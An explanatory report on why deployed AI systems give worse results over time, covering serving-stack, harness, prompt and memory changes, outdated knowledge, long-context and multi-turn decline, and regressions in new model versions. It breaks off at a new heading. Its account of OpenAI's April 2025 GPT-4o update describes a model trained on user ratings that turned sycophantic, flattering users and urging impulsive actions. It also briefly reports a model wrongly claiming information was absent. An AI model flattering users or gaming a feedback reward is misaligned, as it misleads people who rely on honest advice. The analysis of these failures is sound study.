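# Why deployed AI systems get worse over time: causes in the model and causes in its deployment

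## The parts of a deployed AI system and what can change in them

A deployed AI system is a trained model plus everything people need to use it: the computers that run it, the program they type into, the instructions that program adds, and the files and tools the system can use. Most of these systems today use large language models, which produce text one small piece at a time. The model itself consists of its weights, billions of numbers set during training. The weights stay the same until someone replaces them, yet users of chatbots and coding assistants often report that a product is worse than it was a month ago.

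Such reports can be right even when the weights have not changed. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company's coding assistant, Claude Code, got worse in spring 2026 because of changes to its default settings, its instructions and its handling of earlier reasoning, while the underlying model service worked as before. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers regularly report worse results after an update to the software around a model, and that they usually blame the model. Following a single request through the system shows what else could be at fault.

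### One request, from message to reply

Suppose a developer types "the login test fails, please fix it" into a coding agent, a system that can open files and run commands as well as answer. The message goes first to the harness, the software between the user and the model. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) describes how Claude Code's harness combines the message with the system prompt, the definitions of the available tools, a file of project notes, the earlier conversation and any files in use, and sends all of it as one request. The system prompt contains the product operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's messages. The project notes are a simple form of memory, which the harness keeps and includes again in later sessions.

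The developer writes only a small part of the text the model receives, and several other parties write the rest. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the parts of this text for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some instructions come with the program, others come from the user's configuration files, and some tool definitions come from outside servers. OpenAI's server then adds a system message whose content the program on the developer's machine does not control.

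The request also carries settings, which together make up its configuration. One setting, reasoning effort, governs how much work the model puts into a task before it stops. Hallie explains that effort affects not only the length of the model's written reasoning but also how many files an agent opens, how much it checks, and how far it gets before it returns to the user. The model receives the effort level as part of its input, and its training determines how it responds. Anthropic's *Model configuration* warns that the same level name stands for different underlying values on different models. Claude Opus 5.5 runs at "medium" by default, while Opus 5 ran at "high", and in Anthropic's tests Opus 5.5 at medium does at least as well as Opus 5 on coding and knowledge work.

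Next the request reaches the serving stack, the hardware and software that run the weights. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with an integer; Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters. The stack passes these integers through the weights in a long series of matrix multiplications, which produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then draws one token from those probabilities, a step called sampling. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn; at a low temperature, the stack nearly always draws one of the most probable. The stack appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 passes through the weights.

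For an agent, the model's first output is often a tool call, such as a command that runs the failing test, instead of an answer. The harness executes the command, appends the result to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This loop continues until the model produces a message for the user. Each round makes the prompt longer, up to the limit set by the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that the model can handle in one call. Several current Claude models have a context window of a million tokens. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the full record with a shorter one, and the agent continues from there.

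Nothing on this path changes the weights. If the developer pastes in a new library's documentation, the model can use it for that request, but the next user's request starts without it.

### What the output depends on

The reply is a random draw, and it is useful to write down what the draw depends on:

$$y \sim p(y \mid x;\ W, S, C, M)$$

Here $x$ is the user's message and $y$ the reply. $W$ stands for the weights and $S$ for the serving stack. $C$ covers the prompt and settings, including the tools and the harness code that puts the request together. $M$ is memory in a broad sense: the conversation so far, stored notes and any documents the harness has fetched. Because the stack samples one token at a time, the probability of a whole reply is a product,

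$$p(y \mid x;\ W, S, C, M) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x;\ W, S, C, M),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. A tiny shift in the probabilities at one position can therefore send the rest of the reply down another path.

A complaint that "the answers got worse" concerns many replies. Let $D$ be the mix of tasks that people bring to the system, and let $q(x,y)$ be the score that a reply deserves under some standard. Average quality is then

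$$Q = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x;\, W,S,C,M)}\,[\,q(x,y)\,].$$

The formula implies that if $W$ has stayed the same and $Q$ has fallen, at least one of $S$, $C$, $M$, $D$ and $q$ must have changed. Diagnosis is mostly finding out which. However, users see only a handful of draws and never $Q$ itself, so a week of unlucky draws can look like a decline even when no term has changed.

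A deployed model's behavior can change even when its weights do not. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that the weights behind a given model identifier stay fixed, but it makes no such promise about the serving stack, where it may change the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic. According to the same page, an infrastructure update is the most likely explanation when a previously stable model starts to behave differently. OpenAI also changes its serving stack without renaming its models. Its *Changelog* (2026) records that on February 3 the company made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster with the same weights, and that on March 13 it fixed a bug in GPT-5.4's image encoder, after which some answers about images might improve. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that uptime and response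 speed do not reveal such changes. An endpoint, the address through which a provider serves a model to other programs, can stay available and respond at its usual speed while the numerical precision of the weights, the inference engine or the hardware behind it changes.

The serving stack can change a model's output even when nothing in it is faulty. Servers normally process several users' requests in one batch, and the batch can slightly affect the arithmetic. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), a paper on using language models to check regulatory documents, reports a controlled test of this effect on 70 fixed prompts with Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model. With a mode that removes the effect, all 350 outputs were byte-for-byte identical to those from requests sent one at a time. With the mode off, and the same weights, the full text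 varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the final label varied on 5, which would matter to a medical device company.

The prompt and settings, $C$, probably change most often. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, on average, for five open-source coding harnesses, and they show one updating itself without any action by the user. A harness also has many parts that can change separately. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide it into eight:

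- planning
- context and memory
- tools
- standing instructions
- the sandbox that confines the agent
- permissions
- checks on the output
- the runtime that handles retries and time limits

They also collect evidence that these parts matter a great deal. On one benchmark of mobile app development, Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 tasks (2%) in a harness called OpenCode and six (12%) in Cursor. These counts are small and the comparison did not equalise computing effort, so the sixfold ratio is weak evidence by itself. On the hard tasks in CORE-Bench, GPT-4o solved 21.5% with a harness built for that benchmark and 6.7% with a general-purpose one.

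Memory changes as people use the system, even if no one ships an update. Each turn adds to the conversation, and each compaction removes some of it. Bolin notes that outside tool servers can change the list of tools they offer mid-conversation, which alters $C$. Gertler and colleagues add that some agents now edit their own tools and configuration during a run, so the operator's record of the released version may not describe what was running an hour later.

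The last things that can change are the tasks users bring and the standard by which they judge the results. People who come to trust an assistant may give it harder work, and people who have used a better one may rate the old one lower. To the user, both changes look like a decline in the system.

### Degradation, drift, regression and silent failure

Degradation is a fall in output quality on comparable tasks, judged against a stated standard. The standard has to be explicit because a system can hold steady by one measure and get worse by another. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of one harness with the same model and found no significant improvement in the share of bugs fixed, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. A developer who tracks only bug fixes would therefore miss the increase in cost. The US standards agency NIST describes the question for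 people monitoring AI systems as whether a system continues "to work as intended", which assumes that someone has written down what was intended.

Drift is any change over time in inputs, outputs or behaviour, whether or not quality falls. If an assistant starts to answer in bullet points instead of paragraphs, but its answers are as correct and useful as before, it has drifted but not degraded. Real cases are often harder to classify. In the medical device study, Google's gemini-3.8-flash gave each prompt the same label in all five runs on a given day. The next day, under the same identifier, the label changed for one or two prompts, depending on the route to the model. This is drift, but whether quality fell depends on which labels were correct.

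A system's performance can also degrade when the system itself hasn't changed. If a chatbot correctly states a sales tax rate of 19% and the legislature then raises the rate to 21%, the chatbot will keep giving the old answer, which is now wrong. In the formula, $q$ has changed while $p$ has stayed the same. This is called concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and desired outputs. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes it from data drift, in which the inputs themselves change.

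A regression is a degradation that follows a particular change to the system, such as a new release of the harness, so an investigator can look for a change to undo. A silent failure is one that existing monitoring does not detect, so the system appears to work. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) formally defines the idea.

### Model-level and deployment-level causes

A model-level cause of decline is a limit of the weights or their replacement by a new version. A deployment-level cause lies in anything around the weights: the serving stack, the prompt, the settings, the harness, the memory, or other AI agents that have altered any of these. The two kinds of cause need different remedies. Retraining a model will not repair a faulty router. Rewriting a prompt can supply last month's events for one request, but it will not put them into the weights. Bajaj similarly argues for sorting failures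 by system layer, so that each one reaches the team that owns the layer. A stale document index and an unannounced update by the provider can cause the same wrong answer but need different repairs.

Some cases fall between a model change and a deployment change, such as when a product label is switched to different weights. OpenAI announced new snapshots behind its label `chat-latest` on May 5, May 28, June 24 and August 6, 2026. In Claude Code, the label `opus` currently points to Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own service and to Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry, and a conversation that began on Haiku 4.5 under the label `haiku` can resume on Haiku 5.5. In these cases, nobody has edited any weights and the user's settings look the same, but different weights produce the answer. If the newer version does worse, the cause is therefore at the model level.

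A routing rule in the deployment can switch requests between existing models without a new version replacing the old one. When Claude Code's safety classifiers flag a cybersecurity request to Opus 5.5, the harness reruns it on the older Opus 4.8, and the session stays on that model until the user switches back. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts such rules as part of the harness, and a decline that stems from one is best treated as having a deployment-level cause.

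Problems in long sessions are harder to assign to either the model or its deployment. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that when models had to work from the accumulated dialogue, their accuracy fell within the first 20 turns, even though the tasks got no harder and the replies remained coherent. This weakness is in the weights, but it does no harm in a product that ends every conversation after three turns. It begins to hurt when the operator allows longer sessions, so the decline has both a model-level and a deployment-level cause. Either a better model or a harness that keeps the working text short might fix it. The two levels can also be hard to separate because, as Gertler and colleagues mention, developers train some models to work with particular harnesses, so a change of harness can hurt one model and leave another unharmed.

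## How a model with fixed weights gives worse answers: old knowledge, long inputs and long sessions

A model's users can get worse answers over time even if nobody changes its weights or the software around it. This happens because the facts it learned go out of date and because the text it has to work from tends to grow, both within a session and over the life of a project.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

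A developer trains a model on text collected up to a certain date, the knowledge cutoff, and the weights contain nothing from after it. For example, until the end of 2024, a tenant in Germany who objected to the termination of a lease had to do so in a signed letter. Since January 1, 2025, an email has been enough. A model trained before the change will probably still answer that an emailed objection is invalid, and it may cite the old version of the correct section of the civil code.

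In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) assembled 115 legal questions that each depend on an amendment that took effect after the tested models' cutoff. Without any outside text, GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40.0% of them and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24.3%. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would have scored close to 50%. A model that confidently applies the old rule would be expected to score below that, although Claude's score also reflects 22 refusals, while GPT-5.1 had none. Neither model earned full marks for its legal reasoning on any question.

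Researchers described the problem before chatbots became popular. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou et al., 2021) introduced the term "temporal generalization" for a language model's ability to handle text from after its training period, and found that this ability declined as the text got newer. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela et al., 2022) tested models that predict numerical data. Performance degraded with the model's age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some models got worse gradually and others abruptly.

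*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) provides the longest series of measurements of language models in this report, using about 31,500 questions generated from daily news between January 2020 and December 2024. Over that period, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice questions. These figures measure more than stale knowledge, because questions about events before a model's cutoff test its memory, while questions about later events test its ability to forecast.

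The decline also begins before the official cutoff. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) grouped questions by the year of the medical guideline they were about. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. A plausible reason is that a new guideline appears in far fewer documents than one that doctors have cited for a decade. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that a single model can have several partial cutoffs, and that the provider's stated date can differ from the measured one by months or years. An operator who relies on the stated date may therefore trust the model's answers about a period it learned little about.

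A model with old knowledge can write code that calls functions a library's maintainers have since replaced. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models used such outdated calls at rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. It also cites a benchmark for writing code that suits a particular library version, on which the best models succeeded only about half the time.

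### How far search repairs the loss

Search can supply knowledge the weights lack, because the harness adds the results to the prompt. This works very well for simple facts. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026, such as which club a footballer plays for. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, answered 23.3% correctly from memory. With its own web search, it answered 93.5% correctly, not counting questions it declined to answer.

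The remaining errors often occur because the model reads too little of what it finds. In one test in August 2026, Luna searched for PayPal's chief executive, received 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed a name that had been out of date for five months, citing PayPal's own website. A controlled version of the test gave seven model configurations the same search results. Answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model had read only the search snippets and 1.3% of the time when it cited a page it had opened. That comparison alone does not prove that reading helps, because models may open pages for some kinds of question and not others. But on 50 sports claims, gemma-4-31b endorsed the outdated version 14 times when it had to find the right page itself, and never when the researchers put the page in its prompt.

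A few failures remain even then. Walters and colleagues traced some of these through the layers of a small open model, qwen3-8b. The new club ranked above the old one partway through the computation, but the old one overtook it in the final layers.

Questions that require the model to combine several pages are harder. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on such questions. The best, GPT-5.4, scored 48.6% without search and 70.1% with it. To explain the leading models' remaining failures, the researchers checked whether each model had retrieved the necessary evidence, then reran it with only that evidence. The most common cause of failure was that the model had found the evidence but was misled by conflicting pages. GPT-5.4 also did substantially worse with outside search tools than with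 its built-in one, so an operator who changes the search tool can expose a weakness in the weights that the old tool had compensated for.

| Study | Questions | Model | Without search | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and colleagues | German law amended after the cutoff | GPT-5.1 | 40.0% | 47.0% |
| Prior and colleagues | German law amended after the cutoff | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3% | 63.5% |
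| Walters and colleagues | Simple facts that changed after the cutoff | GPT-5.6 Luna | 23.3% | 93.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | Complex questions on fast-changing topics | GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |

Even with web search, both models got many of the law questions wrong. Prior and colleagues got better results by building a database with every version of each statute and giving the models only the versions valid on the date in the question. Both models then reached the right outcome on 83% to 87% of the questions, but accuracy dropped substantially without the date filter. Ordinary web search can also cause the opposite error, in which a model uses current law where an earlier version applies. When a case was governed by an earlier version of the law, models with web search did markedly worse on older cases than on recent ones, probably because search engines favour current text.

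The way questions are written can affect whether a test detects ageing. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to write questions about scientific papers published over 26 months, and eight leading models showed no decline after their cutoffs. Fill-in-the-blank questions made from the same papers did show a decline. The questions about German law were also machine-written and showed a large loss, but a lawyer and two senior law students had checked that each one depended on the amendment.

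### Long inputs

A model can also miss a fact in its prompt, and this becomes more likely as the prompt grows to include more conversation, project notes and files an agent has read.

The best-known study of this effect is *Context Rot* (2025) by Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications. Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. The usual test of long inputs hides a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text, the "haystack", and asks the model about it. Many models get nearly perfect scores, but the question often shares key words with the needle, which makes it easier to find. Chroma varied how closely the question and needle matched, and tried eight input lengths and 11 positions for the needle. Each question and its needle stayed the same as the surrounding text grew, so a harder question could not explain a fall in accuracy.

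Accuracy fell with length in every experiment, and it fell faster when the needle and the question had less in common. Sentences that resembled the needle but did not answer the question lowered accuracy further, especially in longer inputs. For example, if the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, a sentence about advice from a college professor could lead the model to a wrong answer. The needle's position made no notable difference in this test. Models did better when Chroma shuffled the haystack's sentences than when the text was coherent. Chroma does not explain the mechanism.

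In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Chroma took 306 questions about past chats and gave each model either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did much better with the short version. The gap was widest for the Claude models, mainly because they declined to answer when unsure. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, replied that the history did not contain two dates that were in it. Chroma works on retrieval, so it has a commercial interest in showing that short, selected inputs work better, but it published its code so that others can check the results.

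Newer models are much better at finding things in long inputs. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores on MRCR v2, a test in which the model must find a particular one of eight similar items in a long conversation. On inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8%. On inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, they scored 100.0% and 91.5%. These are OpenAI's own figures, at whichever effort setting gave the best result. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) warns against comparing MRCR scores from different sources, so comparing these two models is more reliable than comparing either with another company's model.

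People also use long inputs for tasks where the model must reason about what it finds, and models do less well on these than on finding an item alone. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several did quite well on the easier tasks, but every model's score fell sharply as the tasks got harder. *LEAPS* (2026) compared 30 models on inputs from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. In one of its two task categories, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 2.04 standard deviations above average to 0.82 as the input grew, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 2.07 to 1.28. In the other category, Opus 4.8's score barely changed. GPT-6 Astra is newer than the models in both comparisons and may do better, but we can't tell from its MRCR scores alone.

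### How errors compound

Long tasks have another problem, which would exist even if the model read every prompt perfectly. Suppose that a task takes 100 steps, that each step depends on the one before, and that the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. The chance that it gets all of them right is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

An agent that almost never fails at any given step would still fail at nearly two thirds of such tasks. To complete 90% of them, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

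This calculation assumes that success or failure at one step does not change the odds at the next, that reliability stays constant and that a single error ruins the task. The last assumption fails whenever an agent notices and corrects a mistake, as when a coding agent runs a test, sees it fail and tries again. If the agent corrects nine errors out of ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error, and the chance of success rises from 37% to about 90%. But if longer inputs reduce its reliability evenly from 99% at the first step to 97% at the last, the chance of success without corrections is only about 13%.

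Measured results do not follow the simple formula closely. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on logic problems that required increasingly long chains of deduction. GPT-5.5 stayed highly accurate up to a depth of 16 and then declined. Claude Opus 4.7 matched it up to a depth of 12, dropped sharply between 14 and 16, and was near chance at 22. With a constant error rate, accuracy would have fallen by the same proportion at every step, so a plateau followed by a sharp drop suggests that the error rate per step rises once chains pass a certain length. The inputs also got longer as the chains did, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from longer inputs and how much from longer deductions.

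How much a long session suffers therefore depends heavily on whether the model recovers from its mistakes.

### Conversations over many turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that models often do not recover. The researchers split each of 600 instructions, for tasks such as programming, database queries and arithmetic, into small pieces called shards. One instruction, for example, asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the numbers over the following turns. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn.

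The researchers ran 15 models on these conversations and on two single-message versions of the same tasks, one with the original instruction and one listing all the shards together. They repeated each condition ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations. On average, performance was 39% lower in the multi-turn conversations than with the original instruction. With all the shards in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction over just two turns was enough to cause the problem.

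Laban and colleagues then separated what a model can do at its best from how consistently it does it. For each instruction they defined

$$A = \text{90th percentile of scores}, \qquad U = \text{90th percentile} - \text{10th percentile},$$

where $A$ is aptitude and $U$ is unreliability. In the multi-turn conversations aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but the outcome depended much more on luck.

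Models often failed because they answered too early. In the snowball example, a model that knows only the target and the rate might answer three hours. Once it learns about the melting, it should start again, since Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour and needs five hours. Instead, models tended to fill gaps with assumptions and then rely too much on their own earlier answers. Lowering the temperature to zero still left a gap of around 30 points between good and bad runs. Repeating the user's information helped somewhat. Across four tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the original instruction and 59.1 in the multi-turn version. It scored 65.3 when each message repeated everything the user had already said, and 76.6 when a final message restated it all.

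Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models are capable enough and that the breakdown comes from a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. Their method for closing that gap considerably reduced the loss in a range of models. Models also did well when they received all the shards in one message, which supports the view that they can do the task when they have a complete description of it. If Liu, Zhu and colleagues are right, a better harness might fix much of the problem without new weights. But repeating the user's messages at every turn recovered less than a fifth of GPT-4o's loss, so the harness would have to do more than that.

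The models in the 2025 study are now old, but newer ones still show a decline. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested conversations in which users clarify, reject or revise a request, and compared each one with a matching single message. Performance was lower in the conversations, and in longer ones the loss could persist or deepen. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5 fell from 75.2 points on the first question to 59.0 by the second follow-up. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% to 68.6% over the same number of turns. The last two results are weaker evidence, because the question changes at each turn and later questions may be harder to answer or to grade. They also come from different tasks, so the smaller loss for Opus 4.8 does not prove that newer models cope better.

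Answers can still get worse over several turns when the model is given documents to consult. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found this decline with every retrieval method it tested, and the method with the best single-turn results had the largest decline.

### Agents that build on their own code

A coding agent can carry its mistakes forward even if it starts every session with an empty conversation, because the code it wrote is still there. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints. The agent writes a program from scratch at the first checkpoint of each problem, then extends its own code to meet a new requirement at each later one. In one problem, the agent builds a search tool for Python files and later has to add support for other programming languages, which means a lot of rewriting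 if it has used Python-specific logic throughout. The agent never sees the tests or the earlier conversation, so its earlier mistakes can affect later checkpoints only through the code.

No agent solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints. This measure is strict, since an early bug can cause test failures at every later checkpoint. But even on a more lenient measure, which tests only the core functions of the current checkpoint, the success rate across agents still fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled over the same span.

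The researchers also measured the quality of the code separately from whether it worked. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function $f$ gets a weight

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)},$$

where $CC$ is the number of independent paths through the function and $SLOC$ its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a $CC$ above 10. It rose in 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. For comparison, erosion rose in 53% of 473 open-source Python projects, and it grew about five times as fast per checkpoint in the agents' code as it did per sampled change in the human projects. The comparison is imperfect, because the agents were starting new programs and many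 of the human projects were mature.

The researchers tried to prevent this decline with two prompts, one that listed bad habits to avoid and another that required a written plan first. Both made the code cleaner from the start but had little effect on how quickly it got worse, and quality still declined by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The one exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved from start to finish when it was given the list of bad habits. Cleaner code was not always more correct. With the same list, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

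A developer may therefore find that an agent struggles with a project it handled easily a few months earlier, even though the agent is just as capable. Restoring an older version of the model or harness would not fix the tangled code.

### Compaction

When a long session comes close to filling the context window, the harness compacts it, in outline like this:

1. The harness keeps track of how many tokens the conversation takes up.
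2. When the count passes a set limit, a model writes a summary of the work so far.
3. The harness replaces the older messages and tool results with the summary.
4. The agent continues from the summary, and new messages accumulate after it.
5. When the conversation reaches the limit again, the model summarises the new messages together with the old summary.

Compaction saves space and may improve the model's answers, since the models Chroma tested did much better with 300 relevant tokens than with 113,000 mixed ones. But Chroma selected those 300 tokens knowing the question, whereas a model that summarises a session has to predict what the agent will need later. Its summary might record that the login test now passes but omit that an earlier fix failed because of a time-zone setting. If the agent returns to the problem, it may try the same fix again.

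Repeated compaction makes this worse because each new summary of the early work relies on the previous summary. If one summary omits a detail, the next will lack it too, unless the agent comes across it again. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, and the chances are independent, it has a 59% chance of surviving five. A mistake in a summary can also persist, since the agent no longer has the original text to check it against. The same can happen with notes that a harness keeps between sessions or shares among agents.

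OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can lose details about why a fix failed or how a component behaves. With GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an experimental alternative in Codex, in which the agent keeps notes as it works without repeatedly compressing them into a single summary. The agent can also search the earlier conversation for details missing from the notes, but it has to identify when it needs to search.

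## New model versions that do worse than the ones they replace

A developer normally replaces a model's weights because the new version scores better on average, but some users can still be worse off. Suppose that 90% of the requests to a service improve by 5 points on some quality scale and the other 10% get worse by 20. If $s_k$ is the share of requests of kind $k$ and $\Delta_k$ is the change in their quality, then

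$$\Delta Q = \sum_k s_k \Delta_k = 0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 20 = 2.5.$$

The developer correctly reports an improvement, and the people who send the other tenth of the requests correctly report a decline.

### How an update can help most users and hurt some

A model uses the same weights for every task, so training that changes one behaviour also alters weights that other behaviours depend on. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes an example in GPT-3. People preferred the model's replies after it was trained on human preferences, even when the trained version was more than a hundred times smaller than the original. But scores fell on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing some of the original training text back in greatly reduced these drops.

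The losses can also be scattered across individual questions. If an old version answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a new one answers 84, the new one may have fixed ten answers and broken six. Echterhoff and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, call the broken answers negative flips. They found that these flips occur when a developer swaps the base model and repeats the same task-specific training. An extra training step that favours agreement with the old model's correct answers reduced negative flips from Llama 1 to Llama 2 by up to 40%.

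Prompts are another source of regressions. Operators adjust their prompts until the current model does what they want, so a prompt comes to contain corrections for that model's habits. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to give fewer overly long or bullet-heavy replies, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. An operator who had already written "be brief and avoid bullet points" might now get answers that are too short, and a program that picks out the bullet points might find none. With $W$ for the weights and $C$ for the prompt and settings, as before, the situation can be

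$$Q(W_{\text{new}}, C_{\text{old}}) < Q(W_{\text{old}}, C_{\text{old}}) < Q(W_{\text{new}}, C_{\text{new}}).$$

In this case, the new model does worse than the old one until someone rewrites the prompt for it, and then it does better. The cause is in the model, but the operator can fix the problem without changing the weights.

*Backward compatibility*, a copy of a page from OpenAI's API reference, warns customers that the same messages could work differently on the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies rerun their own test prompts every time the model changes, because a good score on a public benchmark does not show how a model will behave on their own data.

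### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to roll out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw it four days later. The company explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then, in more detail, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

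To update a ChatGPT model, OpenAI fine-tunes a pre-trained base model on good example replies written by people and by existing models. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. Staff test many small changes to this process separately, then combine them in one new model. The April version combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

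One of the changes was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A simple case with two signals shows how this could happen. Let the total reward for a reply $y$ be

$$R(y) = w_1 r_1(y) + w_2 r_2(y),$$

where $r_1$ is the primary signal and $r_2$ is user feedback. Suppose that a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the primary signal counts, the candid reply wins by 0.8 to 0.6. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training makes flattery more likely. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's accounts do not give the real ones.

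In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A user may give a flattering reply a thumbs-up and later regret following it, but the rating records only the first reaction. OpenAI also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

OpenAI had tested the new version in several ways before the release:

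- **Offline evaluations**, which run the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and so on, generally looked good. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, although the company had research under way on related problems such as emotional reliance.
- **A/B tests**, in which a small number of users tried the new version, suggested that they liked it.
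- **Expert testers**, who spend time talking to each new model, had doubts. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but their reports did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

The A/B tests were badly suited to catching this fault because they measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model had just been trained to get good ratings. OpenAI gave more weight to users' favourable reactions in the tests than to the experts' impressions, and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

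The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The restored version gave more balanced replies, which is strong evidence that the new weights were at fault. It is less certain which part of the training caused the problem, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

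OpenAI then changed its release process. Its safety review had mainly blocked releases over direct harms from malicious users, and had used tests of hallucination and deception mostly to track general progress. The company committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a release, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to expert testers, and planned an "alpha" phase in which interested users could try some models early. It had not actively announced the April update because it expected users to notice little difference, but it promised to announce even subtle updates in future, along with their known limitations.

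Users who tried the new GPT-4o rated it better than the version it replaced, but it was more sycophantic, which made it a regression by OpenAI's own written description of how its models should behave.

A smaller incident followed in June 2025. OpenAI had deployed a new version of o4-mini, a reasoning model, to improve the length of its replies. This time automated monitoring covered the behaviour that had changed. It detected an increase in content flags, so OpenAI withdrew the version less than a week after deploying it.

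### When one name covers several models

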